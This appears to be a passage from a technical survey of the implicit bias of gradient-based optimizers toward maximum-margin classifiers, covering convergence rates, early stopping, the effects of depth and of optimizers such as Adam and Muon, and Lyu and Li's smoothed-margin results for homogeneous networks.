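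A similar network with different data gives the same rate. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, place points at −1, 0 and 1 and give the middle one the opposite label, so no linear classifier can separate them. Their network has two neurons with input weights w and −w and a shared bias, plus an output bias. If the weights stay in the region that contains all the perfect classifiers, the boundaries converge to −½ and ½, halfway between the classes. Their exact formula for the trained network puts the right-hand boundary at 0.457 when the step size times the number of steps is a thousand. Squaring that product to a million moves the boundary to 0.479, which again halves the error.

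### Faster schemes

The margin grows slowly because the gradient shrinks. After a million ordinary steps, the gradient is roughly a million times smaller than at the start, so each further step barely moves the weights. Nacson and colleagues compensate by dividing the gradient by the current loss and by √(t + 1), where t is the number of steps. For a linear classifier with the exponential loss, the gap to the maximum margin then shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t, and the limit stays the same. Smorodinsky and colleagues list later methods for linear classifiers with gaps of order 1/t and even e^(−t). They warn that in a nonlinear network such large steps can overshoot and permanently switch off some ReLU neurons. They add that nobody knows whether these methods keep the implicit bias of plain gradient descent in nonlinear networks.

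In 2019 Nacson and colleagues also tried normalised steps on image classifiers, computing each gradient from the full training set. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a two-layer network reached a test error of 1.4%, against 1.91% with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network reached 6.93%, against 9.90%. The same network reached 4.45% with ordinary random batches, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). These test errors don't show whether a larger margin produced the gains.

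Another approach is to keep the step size η constant but make it so large that the loss at first jumps up and down. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024), Wu, Bartlett and colleagues show that this unstable phase ends after a number of steps proportional to η, and that the loss then falls as about 1/(ηt), where t is the number of steps. Over T steps, choosing η in proportion to T brings the loss down to about 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. They also give a data set on which no constant step size can make the loss fall faster than 1/T if the loss never rises.

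In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a large step size η divided by the current loss. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and γ is the largest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest training point. After 1/γ² steps, the average of the weights so far has a loss of at most e^(−γ²η/4). Since η can be arbitrarily large, the loss at that point can be made arbitrarily small. They also prove that no method using only gradients of the full training loss is guaranteed to find a separator in substantially fewer than 1/γ² steps.

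| Step size | Training loss | Gap to the maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| Small and constant | 1/t | 1/log t |
| Divided by the loss, shrinking like 1/√t (Nacson and colleagues) | e^(−c√t) for some constant c | log t/√t |
| Constant, proportional to the budget T (Wu and colleagues) | about 1/T² | no result |
| Divided by the loss, with large η (Zhang and colleagues) | e^(−γ²η/4) after 1/γ² steps | no result |

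The last two rows show why a tiny loss is poor evidence of a large margin. Huge steps make the weights long almost at once, and any separator has a tiny loss if its weights are long enough. Wu and colleagues note that for any fixed η, however large, the direction still converges to the maximum margin in the long run. When η grows with the step budget, the existing proofs no longer apply, and Wu and colleagues' own bound on the length of the weights is too loose to guarantee a good margin.

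In the three-point ReLU network, Nguyen and colleagues let the step size grow in proportion to |w|. The loss then falls like 1/(t log t) instead of 1/t. The limiting direction is the same, and the weights still grow only like log t, so the boundary approaches its limit no faster in order of magnitude.

### Is the limit worth reaching?

A classifier can predict new data well long before it is close to the maximum-margin direction. Shamir (2021), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proves this for linear classifiers when the whole population, not just the training sample, is separable with margin γ. After T steps on m training points, the error on new data is at most 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), up to logarithmic factors. This bound falls until T reaches about m and then stays near the best that any algorithm could guarantee, however long training continues.

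The proof compares the trained weights with a maximum-margin separator scaled to have the same loss. Gradient descent from the origin never produces weights more than twice as long as that separator. A low average loss means that most points have large margins before normalisation, and because the length of the weights is bounded, most still have good margins after it. More exactly, for any α between 0 and 1, gradient flow gives all but a fraction (γ²T)^(−α) of the points a margin above (1 − α)γ/2. The remaining points can take much longer. Shamir constructs data in which a small group of points stays misclassified until the large group has a comfortable margin, and classifying every point correctly takes at least on the order of m/γ² steps.

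He also tested the theory on the MNIST digits 4 and 7, after removing 212 images that a linear classifier got wrong. The largest possible margin was about 0.0187. After 100,000 steps on 10,000 images, the unit weight vector was still at least 0.56 away from the maximum-margin one, an angle of more than 32 degrees. Yet the test error stayed close to the training error throughout. The distance would have to be below 0.0187 for closeness alone to guarantee that every training image is classified correctly. If the distance kept falling like 1/log t, that would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

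When labels are noisy, continuing to train towards the maximum-margin limit can do harm. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study Gaussian inputs with random labels whose probabilities follow a logistic model. No classifier can predict such labels perfectly, but when the inputs have more effective dimensions than there are training points, the training set is still separable, and gradient descent eventually fits the noise along with the signal.

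The predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows if training stops at the right time. Training forever sends the expected loss on new data to infinity and leaves the probabilities wrong by at least a fixed amount. This qualifies the advice from Soudry and colleagues to watch the validation error instead of the validation loss. A rising loss may be harmless if only the predicted class matters, but it is a problem if anyone uses the probabilities.

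Fitting all the noisy labels can also make the predicted classes less accurate. For one family of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all n training labels has an error above the best possible by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Such a classifier needs exponentially many examples to make that excess small, whereas early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. The lower bound applies to every separator, so it does not show that the maximum-margin separator is worse than others, though they conjecture that a stronger bound holds for it. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the early-stopping result assumes an ideally tuned stopping time.

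Stopping gradient descent early resembles adding a penalty on the norm of the weights. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps of size η from the origin with the weights that minimise the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and small enough η, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. Like the minimiser with a fixed penalty, an early-stopped classifier is generally not a maximum-margin solution.

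Shamir's theorem and the early-stopping theorem do not conflict, because Shamir assumes a population without noise. Good performance does not depend on getting close to the maximum-margin direction in either setting. Shamir's classifiers do well while still far from that direction, and with noisy labels the best stopping time comes well before training gets close to it.

### Points off the margin at realistic training lengths

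Because convergence is so slow, points beyond the margin still count at realistic training lengths. How much they count follows from the pull of about 1/t^m that a point with margin m under ŵ has at time t. The table gives the current pull and the total pull so far, each as a percentage of the figure for a support vector, counting from t = 1 and ignoring the residual:

| Margin under ŵ | Current pull, t = 1,000 | Current pull, t = 1,000,000 | Total so far, t = 1,000 | Total so far, t = 1,000,000 |
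|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 25% | 72% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 28% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹⁰% | 7% | 4% |

A point twice as far from the boundary as the support vectors adds almost nothing to the weights after the first thousand steps, but after a million steps its early contribution is still 7% of a support vector's contribution.

Real data sets can also have far more points beyond the margin than on it. Suppose there are a thousand points with a margin of 1.1 for every support vector. Even if the weights already follow ŵ log t, the sizes of those points' pulls add up to more than the support vector's until t is about 10³⁰. Ji and Telgarsky proved a related lower bound, which Shamir cites. On some data sets with m points, the distance to the maximum-margin direction after T steps is at least proportional to log m/log T. That ratio is 1 when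 m and T are both a million.

Normalised steps would shorten this phase for a linear classifier. Under Nacson and colleagues' scheme, the margins grow roughly like √t instead of log t, so the relative contribution of a point beyond the margin to the gradient falls exponentially in √t. Under ordinary gradient descent, deleting such a point and retraining for the same time can visibly change the classifier. In the example with p and q, all of the remaining angle comes from q, although its multiplier is zero.

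## How depth and the optimizer change which margin is maximised

Gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the separator with the largest L2 margin. Maximising the margin in another norm can give a different separator with different support vectors. The relevant norm depends on the network's architecture and on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps.

### One data set, three norms

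Let p now be (1, 3) and q be (2.5, 0.9), both with the label +1. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any weight. Solving the margin problem under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms gives this:

| Norm | Direction of w | Margins of p and q | Support vectors | Direction without p | Direction without q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (7, 5) | 1 and 1 | p and q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| L2 | (7, 5) | 1 and 1 | p and q | (2.5, 0.9) | (1, 3) |
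| L∞ | (1, 1) | 1.18 and 1 | q | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Under the L2 norm, w is about 0.04p + 0.11q, so both points have positive multipliers. The L∞ case is easier to solve by fixing the largest weight at 1 and maximising the smallest margin. Both points have positive coordinates, so raising either weight raises both margins, and the best choice is w = (1, 1). The margins are then 4 for p and 3.4 for q, so only q is a support vector.

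Deleting q still does not change the L∞ separator, because p alone also leads to (1, 1). Under the L2 norm, w must equal a weighted sum of the support vectors. The L∞ KKT conditions only require that sum to agree in sign with w on the coordinates where w is largest in absolute value, and to be zero elsewhere. Many data sets meet that condition with the same w, so a support vector can have a positive multiplier even though deleting it does not change w.

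### Fully connected linear networks

A deep linear network computes W_L···W₂W₁x, with no activation function between its layers. The product of the matrices acts as a single weight vector β, the predictor, so the network can represent every linear classifier and no others. Training the network still differs from training β directly, because gradient descent updates the matrices and the loss is not convex in them.

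Depth does not affect the limit if the network is linear and fully connected and has one output. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved this using a conserved quantity. In the smallest case, β = ab for two numbers a and b. If g is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to β, gradient flow gives da/dt = bg and db/dt = ag, so a² − b² stays constant. For matrices, the same calculation shows that Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ stays constant for every pair of adjacent layers, so the difference between their squared norms does too. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that this difference also stays constant in ReLU networks, so layers that all start small remain balanced.

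As the weights grow without bound, the difference between Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ and WₖWₖᵀ left over from the start becomes negligible relative to their size. Adjacent layers then have nearly the same singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. The layers also align, so that the direction in which one layer gives its strongest output is the one to which the next layer responds most. The last layer is a single row, so it has only one non-zero singular value. The layer before it must therefore be close to rank one, and so must each earlier layer. In Ji and Telgarsky's bound, the squares of all but the largest singular value of a layer add up to at most a constant set by the starting weights, while the largest grows without limit.

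In the limit, each layer passes on a single number, and β points in the one direction the first layer responds to. To find that direction, Ji and Telgarsky split the first layer into a part along the L2 maximum-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. Whenever the perpendicular part is a substantial share of the layer, the gradient stops it from growing. The layer as a whole keeps growing, so the perpendicular share goes to zero.

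The result holds for the logistic and exponential losses and almost all separable data sets whose support vectors span the space. It also requires the starting loss to be no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. Without this condition, training can fail. For example, if β = ab, the only training point is at 1, and training starts at a = 1 and b = −1, then a and b shrink towards zero at the same rate, so the network never classifies the point correctly.

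### Diagonal and convolutional linear networks

We can also see why depth makes no difference here from the size of the weights needed to produce a given β. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) calculated the smallest possible sum of squared weights for several architectures. For a fully connected network of depth L, it is L‖β‖^(2/L), where ‖β‖ is the L2 norm. This increases with ‖β‖ at every depth, so minimising the sum of squared weights always minimises ‖β‖ too.

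The result is different for a diagonal network, in which each layer multiplies every coordinate by a separate weight. Each coefficient βᵢ is then a product of L weights, and the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is L Σ|βᵢ|^(2/L). At depth two, this is twice the L1 norm of β. At greater depths, minimising it favours sparse predictors more strongly. Splitting a coefficient of 1 into two coefficients of 0.5 leaves the sum unchanged at depth two but raises it by 41% at depth four.

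The dynamics of a two-layer diagonal network show the same preference. If the two weights whose product is βᵢ are equal in size, βᵢ changes at a rate of 2|βᵢ| times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Large coefficients therefore grow faster than small ones with the same gradient.

For p and q, the two-layer diagonal network has the L1 solution, (7, 5). At depth four, the predictor that needs the smallest weight norm is (1, 0). It gives p a margin of 1 and q a margin of 2.5, so p is now the only support vector. Training may not reach this predictor, because for depths above two the margin problem for β is not convex and the theory guarantees only a stationary point. The (7, 5) solution is also a stationary point.

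Convolutional layers slide a filter along the input. Gunasekar and colleagues study one-dimensional filters that are as long as the input and wrap around at its ends. A Fourier transform rewrites an input as a sum of waves and turns convolution into multiplication, so such a network is a diagonal network acting on frequencies. With two layers, gradient descent converges to the separator whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest L1 norm, so it favours predictors that use few frequencies.

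An input with two coordinates has two frequencies, and the coefficients of β at those frequencies are (β₁ + β₂)/√2 and (β₁ − β₂)/√2. Their absolute values add up to √2 times the L∞ norm of β, which is the larger of |β₁| and |β₂|. Plain gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network should therefore end at (1, 1) on p and q, with q as the only support vector. The fully connected network ends at (7, 5) with the same data, loss and optimizer, although both networks can represent every linear classifier.

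These convergence results assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, analyse all three architectures in one framework and need fewer such assumptions. Gunasekar and colleagues expect some related preference in real convolutional networks, which use many short filters in parallel with pooling and nonlinear activations, but they do not prove one. They also point out that the equivalence for fully connected networks depends on having one output. With several outputs, earlier results imply that a two-layer network minimises the sum of the singular values of the combined matrix. A linear classifier instead minimises the sum of the squared entries of its weight matrix.

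### Margins in the space of weights and in the space of predictors

The margin problem for a deep linear network has two forms. In parameter space, the problem is to find the smallest weights that meet the margin constraints. In predictor space, it is to find the linear predictor β that meets those constraints and can be produced by the smallest weights. For a two-layer diagonal network, this is the β with the smallest L1 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the two problems have the same optima but not the same stationary points.

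The two-layer diagonal network illustrates this on p and q. Write β₁ = a₁b₁ and β₂ = a₂b₂, and set a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. The predictor is (1, 0), and p lies on the margin. Changing only a₂ or only b₂ leaves the predictor unchanged, because the other is zero. The weights meet all the KKT conditions in parameter space, with a multiplier of 1 for p and 0 for q. In predictor space, the problem is convex, and its solution is (7, 5)/22, with an L1 norm of 0.55. The predictor (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1 and is not a stationary point there.

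A KKT point in parameter space can thus give the wrong support vectors for the predictor-space problem. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore proved their results about β separately for each architecture. For nonlinear networks, the general theorems give only the parameter-space conditions, and Yun and colleagues object that these conditions reveal little about the function a specific architecture learns.

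### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent follows the negative gradient because, among short steps of a given L2 length, that one lowers the loss most. If we measure length with a different norm, the best step changes. With the L1 norm, it changes a single weight, as in coordinate descent. With the L∞ norm, it changes every weight by the same amount, each in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry, as in sign descent.

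Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that steepest descent in any norm reaches the largest margin for that norm. The result covers linear classifiers with the exponential loss, separable data, any starting point and small enough steps. With infinitely small steps, the argument runs as follows:

- Let γ be the largest smallest-margin that any weights of norm 1 achieve. A move in the direction of those weights lowers each point's loss at a rate of at least γ times that loss, so it lowers the total loss L(w) at a rate of at least γL(w) per unit of distance.
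- Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast as any other move of the same length. The quantity log(1/L(w)) therefore rises by at least γ per unit of distance, while ‖w‖ rises by at most 1.
- No point's loss exceeds the total, so the smallest margin is at least log(1/L(w)). Divided by ‖w‖, it is at least γ minus a term that shrinks to zero. It cannot exceed γ, so it converges to γ.

The negative gradient is always a positive combination of p and q, which both have positive coordinates, so each step of sign descent raises both weights by the same amount. Starting from the origin, the weights point in the direction (1, 1) from the first step onward.

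Some optimizers don't maximise the margin in any fixed norm. AdaGrad divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of its past squares. Gunasekar and colleagues show that on separable data these sums stay finite, so early gradients affect the scaling of every later step. The limiting direction can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size.

### Adam and the L∞ margin

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then moves the weight by −ηm/√v. If the gradient g changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so the step is close to η times the sign of −g.

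*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) shows that when Adam trains a linear classifier, the smallest margin divided by the L∞ norm of the weights converges to its largest possible value. The result assumes that Adam computes every gradient from the full training set, and that the learning rates shrink to zero but add up to infinity. Convergence can be much faster than for gradient descent because Adam's steps do not shrink along with the gradient. With a learning rate of 1/√t, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), but the guaranteed rate is only 1/log t when the learning rate is 1/t.

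This theory leaves out the stability constant, a number of about 10⁻⁸ that programmers in practice add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient goes to zero on separable data, so the constant eventually dominates the denominator. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and earlier work proved that its limit is the L2 solution. But Zhang and colleagues argue that training seldom lasts long enough for the constant to matter, and in their simulations the L∞ theory described Adam correctly even with the constant included.

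### Adam and Muon on nonlinear networks

Muon is a newer optimizer for weight matrices. Before each step, it sets all non-zero singular values of the running average of a layer's gradient to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix. When several layers are trained together, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer.

For homogeneous networks in general, *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extended the analysis of gradient descent to steepest descent in any norm. (It names margins after the dual norm, so its "L1 margin" is the L∞ margin here.) Adam and Muon use running averages, however, and so follow steepest descent only approximately. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that the approximation is good enough under these assumptions:

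- The network is homogeneous of degree L and smooth in its weights. This admits the activation max(0, z)² but not the ordinary ReLU.
- The learning rates add up to infinity but shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1). For degree 4, that means faster than t^(−0.75).
- The weights converge in direction, and the limit classifies every training point correctly with a positive margin. Gronich and Vardi assume this rather than prove it.
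- Adam has no stability constant, and every gradient entry is non-zero at the start.

With infinitely small steps and the gradient of the full training loss, the limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the margin problem. The norm in that problem is the L∞ norm for Adam and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon. Many practitioners use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The norm is then the larger of two quantities: the largest absolute value among the Adam weights, and the largest spectral norm among the Muon matrices multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing either learning rate alone therefore changes which margin training should favour, according to the theory.

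Deep linear networks are smooth, so these norms can be translated into constraints on β. In a diagonal network whose weights are at most c in absolute value, each coefficient can reach c^L regardless of the others. The best solution in Adam's norm is therefore the L∞ separator at every depth, and the preference for sparse weights disappears. In a fully connected network with one output, layers of spectral norm at most c can produce exactly those β whose L2 norm is at most c^L, so the best solution in Muon's norm is the ordinary L2 separator. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches either optimum, since a KKT point may not be optimal.

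Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸, with ten random seeds per setting. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) the largest L∞ margins, with Signum's larger than Adam's. In the second half of training, the cosine similarity between the current and final weights stayed above 0.99, which supports the assumption that the weights converge in direction.

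The ranking was the same with ordinary ReLU activations, which the theorem does not cover. Gronich and Vardi would need a further condition to extend the proof to ReLU, which holds, for instance, if each neuron eventually stops switching on or off for each training point. That condition appeared to fail in their ReLU runs. A four-layer ReLU network that separated cats from airplanes in 4,096 CIFAR-10 images also gave the predicted ranking. These comparisons are good evidence that the optimizer affects which margin grows, but they do not show how close any run came to the largest possible margin, which nobody knows how to compute for such networks.

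### Small batches

Gradient descent on a linear classifier keeps its L2 max-margin limit when it uses random batches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, found that Adam can lose its L∞ max-margin limit when it runs on one example at a time. Adam divides m, a running average of the gradients, by √v, where v is a running average of their squares. Suppose one weight's gradient is 1 on one example and −0.9 on another. If both examples are in the same batch, Adam divides their mean gradient, 0.05, by its own size and takes a full step. If Adam runs on one example at a time, m still averages about 0.05, but √v is about 0.95, so the net step is about a twentieth as large. A weight with similar gradients on all examples still takes nearly full steps.

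The limit then depends on the data:

| Training points | Limit of Adam with one example per step |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4) | L2 solution |
| (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 2, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 8) | L∞ solution |
| 10 random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions | neither, but closer to L2 |

In the first data set, each point's coordinates all have the same absolute value. Adam's denominators are then equal for all weights, so it doesn't rescale one weight relative to another. Baek and colleagues proved convergence to the L2 solution for all data of this type, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

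For general data, they analysed a simplified version of Adam in which v averages over a very long time, again assuming convergence in direction. The limit direction has the largest margin under a weighted L2 norm. The weight on coordinate k is √(Σ cₙ²xₙₖ²), where xₙₖ is the k-th coordinate of point n and the cₙ are the multipliers of the same margin problem, rescaled to sum to 1. The support vectors therefore help set the norm that determines which points are support vectors. On the Gaussian data, Adam with one example per step converged to the direction this formula predicts.

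Signum approximately keeps the L∞ limit at any batch size if its momentum parameter is close enough to 1, because it then averages over the whole data set before taking signs. With k batches per pass through the data, the guarantee of Baek and colleagues requires the gap between the parameter and 1 to shrink roughly like 1/k². At a thousand batches, the gap must be well below a millionth for inputs of ordinary size, whereas practitioners often set the parameter to 0.9, which leaves a gap of 0.1. Their experiment used 0.99, but with only ten training points. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) reports similar results for a wider family of methods that includes Muon. Without momentum, only full batches guarantee convergence in the worst case. Momentum allows small batches to come close to the maximum margin. Variance reduction, a technique for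 cancelling batch noise, restores the full-batch limit exactly but slows convergence.

### Mirror flow

Mirror flow is a variant of gradient flow that applies the gradient to a transformed copy of the weights, ∇R(w), where R is a convex function called the potential. With loss L, the weights follow d∇R(w)/dt = −∇L(w), which is ordinary gradient flow when R = ½‖w‖². In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved that mirror flow on homogeneous networks, including ReLU ones, with the exponential loss converges in direction to a KKT point of a margin-maximisation problem. The shape of R at very large weights determines the norm used in that problem. The hyperbolic entropy, a potential whose second derivative for each weight w is 1/√(w² + λ), gives the L1 norm.

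The two-layer diagonal network is an example of this. If a² − b² stays equal to δ, then β = ab changes at a rate of 2√(β² + δ²/4) times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to β. This is mirror flow with the hyperbolic entropy and λ = δ²/4, except for the factor of 2, which only changes the speed. Adding a layer can therefore be equivalent to changing the optimizer.

This form also shows why the L1 preference can take a long time to appear. While the weights are small compared with √λ, the factor √(w² + λ) is nearly constant, so mirror flow behaves like ordinary gradient flow. A linear classifier's weights grow only about logarithmically with time, so they take time exponential in √λ to outgrow √λ. Jacobs and Montúfar show that potentials with the same limiting margin can differ exponentially in how long they take to approach it.

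The choice of potential affected the hidden neurons too. When Jacobs and Montúfar trained two-layer networks to imitate a smaller "teacher" network, the hyperbolic entropy produced only a few active neurons, which aligned with the teacher's. A potential based on the L3 norm produced many active neurons, and these also aligned with the teacher's.

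## What is proved for deep nonlinear networks

Nobody has a general formula for the classifier that gradient descent approaches in nonlinear networks. In 2019, Lyu and Li proved two weaker results for homogeneous networks. They showed that a certain quantity never decreases late in training and that the limit must satisfy a set of equations. Most later work relaxes their assumptions.

### The smoothed margin

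Let qₙ be the margin of training point n and ρ the norm of the weights. Since L is the degree of homogeneity here, write E for the total training loss, which for the exponential loss is Σ e^(−qₙ). The normalised margin is the smallest qₙ divided by ρ^L. It is awkward to follow over time, because the smallest margin can pass from one point to another and can shrink for a while. Lyu and Li replace the smallest margin with log(1/E), which gives the smoothed normalised margin

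γ̃ = log(1/E) / ρ^L.

The sum E is at least its largest term and at most N times that term, where N is the number of training points. So log(1/E) is below the smallest margin by at most log N. The two normalised margins therefore differ by at most (log N)/ρ^L, which goes to zero as the weights grow.

The theorem requires a homogeneous network, an exponential-tailed loss and a mild regularity condition that ReLU networks meet. It also requires that at some moment E falls below the loss of a single point lying exactly on the decision boundary. That loss is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the logistic loss. From then on, gradient flow has these properties:

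- γ̃ never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes.
- E goes to zero and ρ grows without bound.
- Every limit point of the direction w/ρ, meaning a direction to which the weights keep coming back arbitrarily closely, is that of a KKT point of the margin problem in parameter space.

Below the threshold, the network must classify every training point correctly, because one mistake would push E above it. But a network can classify every point correctly for thousands of epochs before E falls below the threshold and the theorem applies. E is a sum over the training points, so with the logistic loss the average loss has to be below (log 2)/N, which is about 0.000014 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, the training error had reached zero by epoch 2,000, but the training loss was still 0.00003 at epoch 4,000.

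### Why it can only rise

Homogeneity means that qₙ(cw) = c^L qₙ(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity:

∇qₙ · w = L qₙ.

For a linear classifier, L is 1 and ∇qₙ is xₙ, so the identity is just the definition of the margin.

Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the weights move with velocity Σ e^(−qₙ) ∇qₙ. This velocity has a radial part, along w, which changes the length of the weights, and a tangential part, at right angles to w, which changes their direction. Euler's identity gives the radial part:

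ρ · dρ/dt = w · dw/dt = L Σ e^(−qₙ) qₙ ≥ L E log(1/E).

The inequality holds because every qₙ is at least log(1/E). The right-hand side is positive once E is below 1, so the weights grow from then on.

Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to its squared speed. By Pythagoras, −dE/dt = (dρ/dt)² + s², where s is the tangential speed. Combining this with the inequality above gives

d/dt log log(1/E) = (−dE/dt) / (E log(1/E)) ≥ L (dρ/dt)/ρ + L s²/(ρ · dρ/dt).

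The first term on the right is the growth rate of ρ^L. Subtracting it leaves the growth rate of the smoothed margin:

d/dt log γ̃ ≥ L s²/(ρ · dρ/dt) ≥ 0.

Growth in the weight norm ρ alone raises log(1/E) at least as fast as ρ^L, and any change in the weights' direction lowers the loss further without increasing ρ.

A network with two weights and output ab shows this in numbers. Give it one training point, at 1 with the label +1, and start at a = 2 and b = 0.5. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 3.75, which determines the norm for every value of the output:

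| Output ab | Loss | a² + b² | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.25 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 7.08 | 0.424 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 20.3 | 0.491 |

The largest possible normalised margin is 0.5, reached when a = b. At the start, the weights move almost twice as fast sideways as outward, and the margin rises quickly. Later they move almost entirely outward, and the margin levels off.

### From a rising margin to the KKT conditions

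The same inequality leads to the KKT conditions if one measures time by log ρ. On that clock, log γ̃ grows at a rate of at least L times the squared speed of the direction. But γ̃ cannot exceed the largest normalised margin that any weights achieve, while log ρ increases forever. There must therefore be arbitrarily late moments when the direction hardly moves. At such a moment, the velocity is nearly parallel to the weights:

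w ≈ constant × Σ e^(−qₙ) ∇qₙ.

The coefficients are positive. Because the margins grow like ρ^L, a point whose margin exceeds the smallest one by a fixed percentage has a negligible coefficient. When the weights are rescaled so that the smallest margin is 1, these properties are approximately the KKT conditions, with w = Σ αₙ∇qₙ in place of the linear w = Σ αₙxₙ. Lyu and Li then show that every limit point of the direction is a limit of such approximate KKT points and is therefore the direction of an exact KKT point.

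### Loss and norm at different depths

Once γ̃ has levelled off, log(1/E) is proportional to ρ^L and the gradient has a length of about Eρ^(L−1). The loss therefore falls at a rate of about E²ρ^(2L−2), and solving for E gives the rates that Lyu and Li prove:

E is of order 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)), and ρ is of order (log t)^(1/L).

For L = 1 these are the rates for linear classifiers. Depth makes the loss fall slightly faster but slows the growth of the weights:

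| Degree L | Order of the loss | Growth of the norm when t is squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/t | 100% |
| 2 | 1/(t log t) | 41% |
| 5 | 1/(t (log t)^1.6) | 15% |
| 16 | 1/(t (log t)^1.875) | 4% |

The unnormalised margins grow like ρ^L, which means they grow like log t at any depth. The gap between the smoothed and the true normalised margin can therefore shrink as slowly as (log N)/log t.

### Finite steps and random batches

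For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li assume that the output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, whose output has kinks. If a finite step crosses a kink, the gradient at the start of the step no longer controls how much the loss falls. The step size can be a small constant, or it can grow roughly in proportion to 1/E as the loss E falls.

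*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) covers ReLU networks trained with a constant step size on random batches. It shows that the direction of the weights follows a noisy gradient ascent on the margin over the unit sphere. The effective step size shrinks as the loss falls, and the batch noise shrinks with it. The direction approaches the same set of KKT points as in Lyu and Li's theorem.

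This result needs a stronger assumption. Lyu and Li assume that the loss falls below the threshold once, and prove that it then stays there. Schechtman and Schreuder assume that the normalised margin stays above some positive number for the rest of training. With random batches and kinks, there is no proof that a later step cannot undo the fit.

### Does the direction settle?

Lyu and Li's theorem describes limit points of the direction, and there could be many of them. Their inequality bounds the integral of the direction's squared speed, with log ρ as time, but not the integral of the speed itself, which is the distance travelled. If the speed at time u were 1/u, for example, the integral of its square would be finite but the distance would be infinite.

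Gradient flow can drive the normalised margin to its maximum without the weights ever settling on a direction. One example is a homogeneous, infinitely differentiable function of three weights whose normalised margin has a spiral groove. From suitable starting points, gradient flow follows the groove outward forever, and the direction of the weights keeps going around a circle. Every direction on that circle has the largest possible normalised margin, so the margin still converges to its maximum.

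*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proved that this cannot happen to the homogeneous networks people build. The proof requires the network to be "definable", a term from logic for a class of functions that cannot oscillate infinitely often. The class includes all functions built in finitely many steps from polynomials, exponentials, maxima and minima. It therefore includes networks with linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, but not the spiral.

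For definable functions, Ji and Telgarsky find an increasing function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0 such that, late in training, the distance the direction still has to travel is at most a constant times Ψ(a − γ̃), where γ̃ is the smoothed margin and a is its limit. Any movement of the direction must come with a large enough increase in margin, and the margin can increase only by a finite amount, so the path on the unit sphere has finite length and the direction converges. Earlier theorems of this kind excluded either the kinks of ReLU or the exponential in the loss, so Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory.

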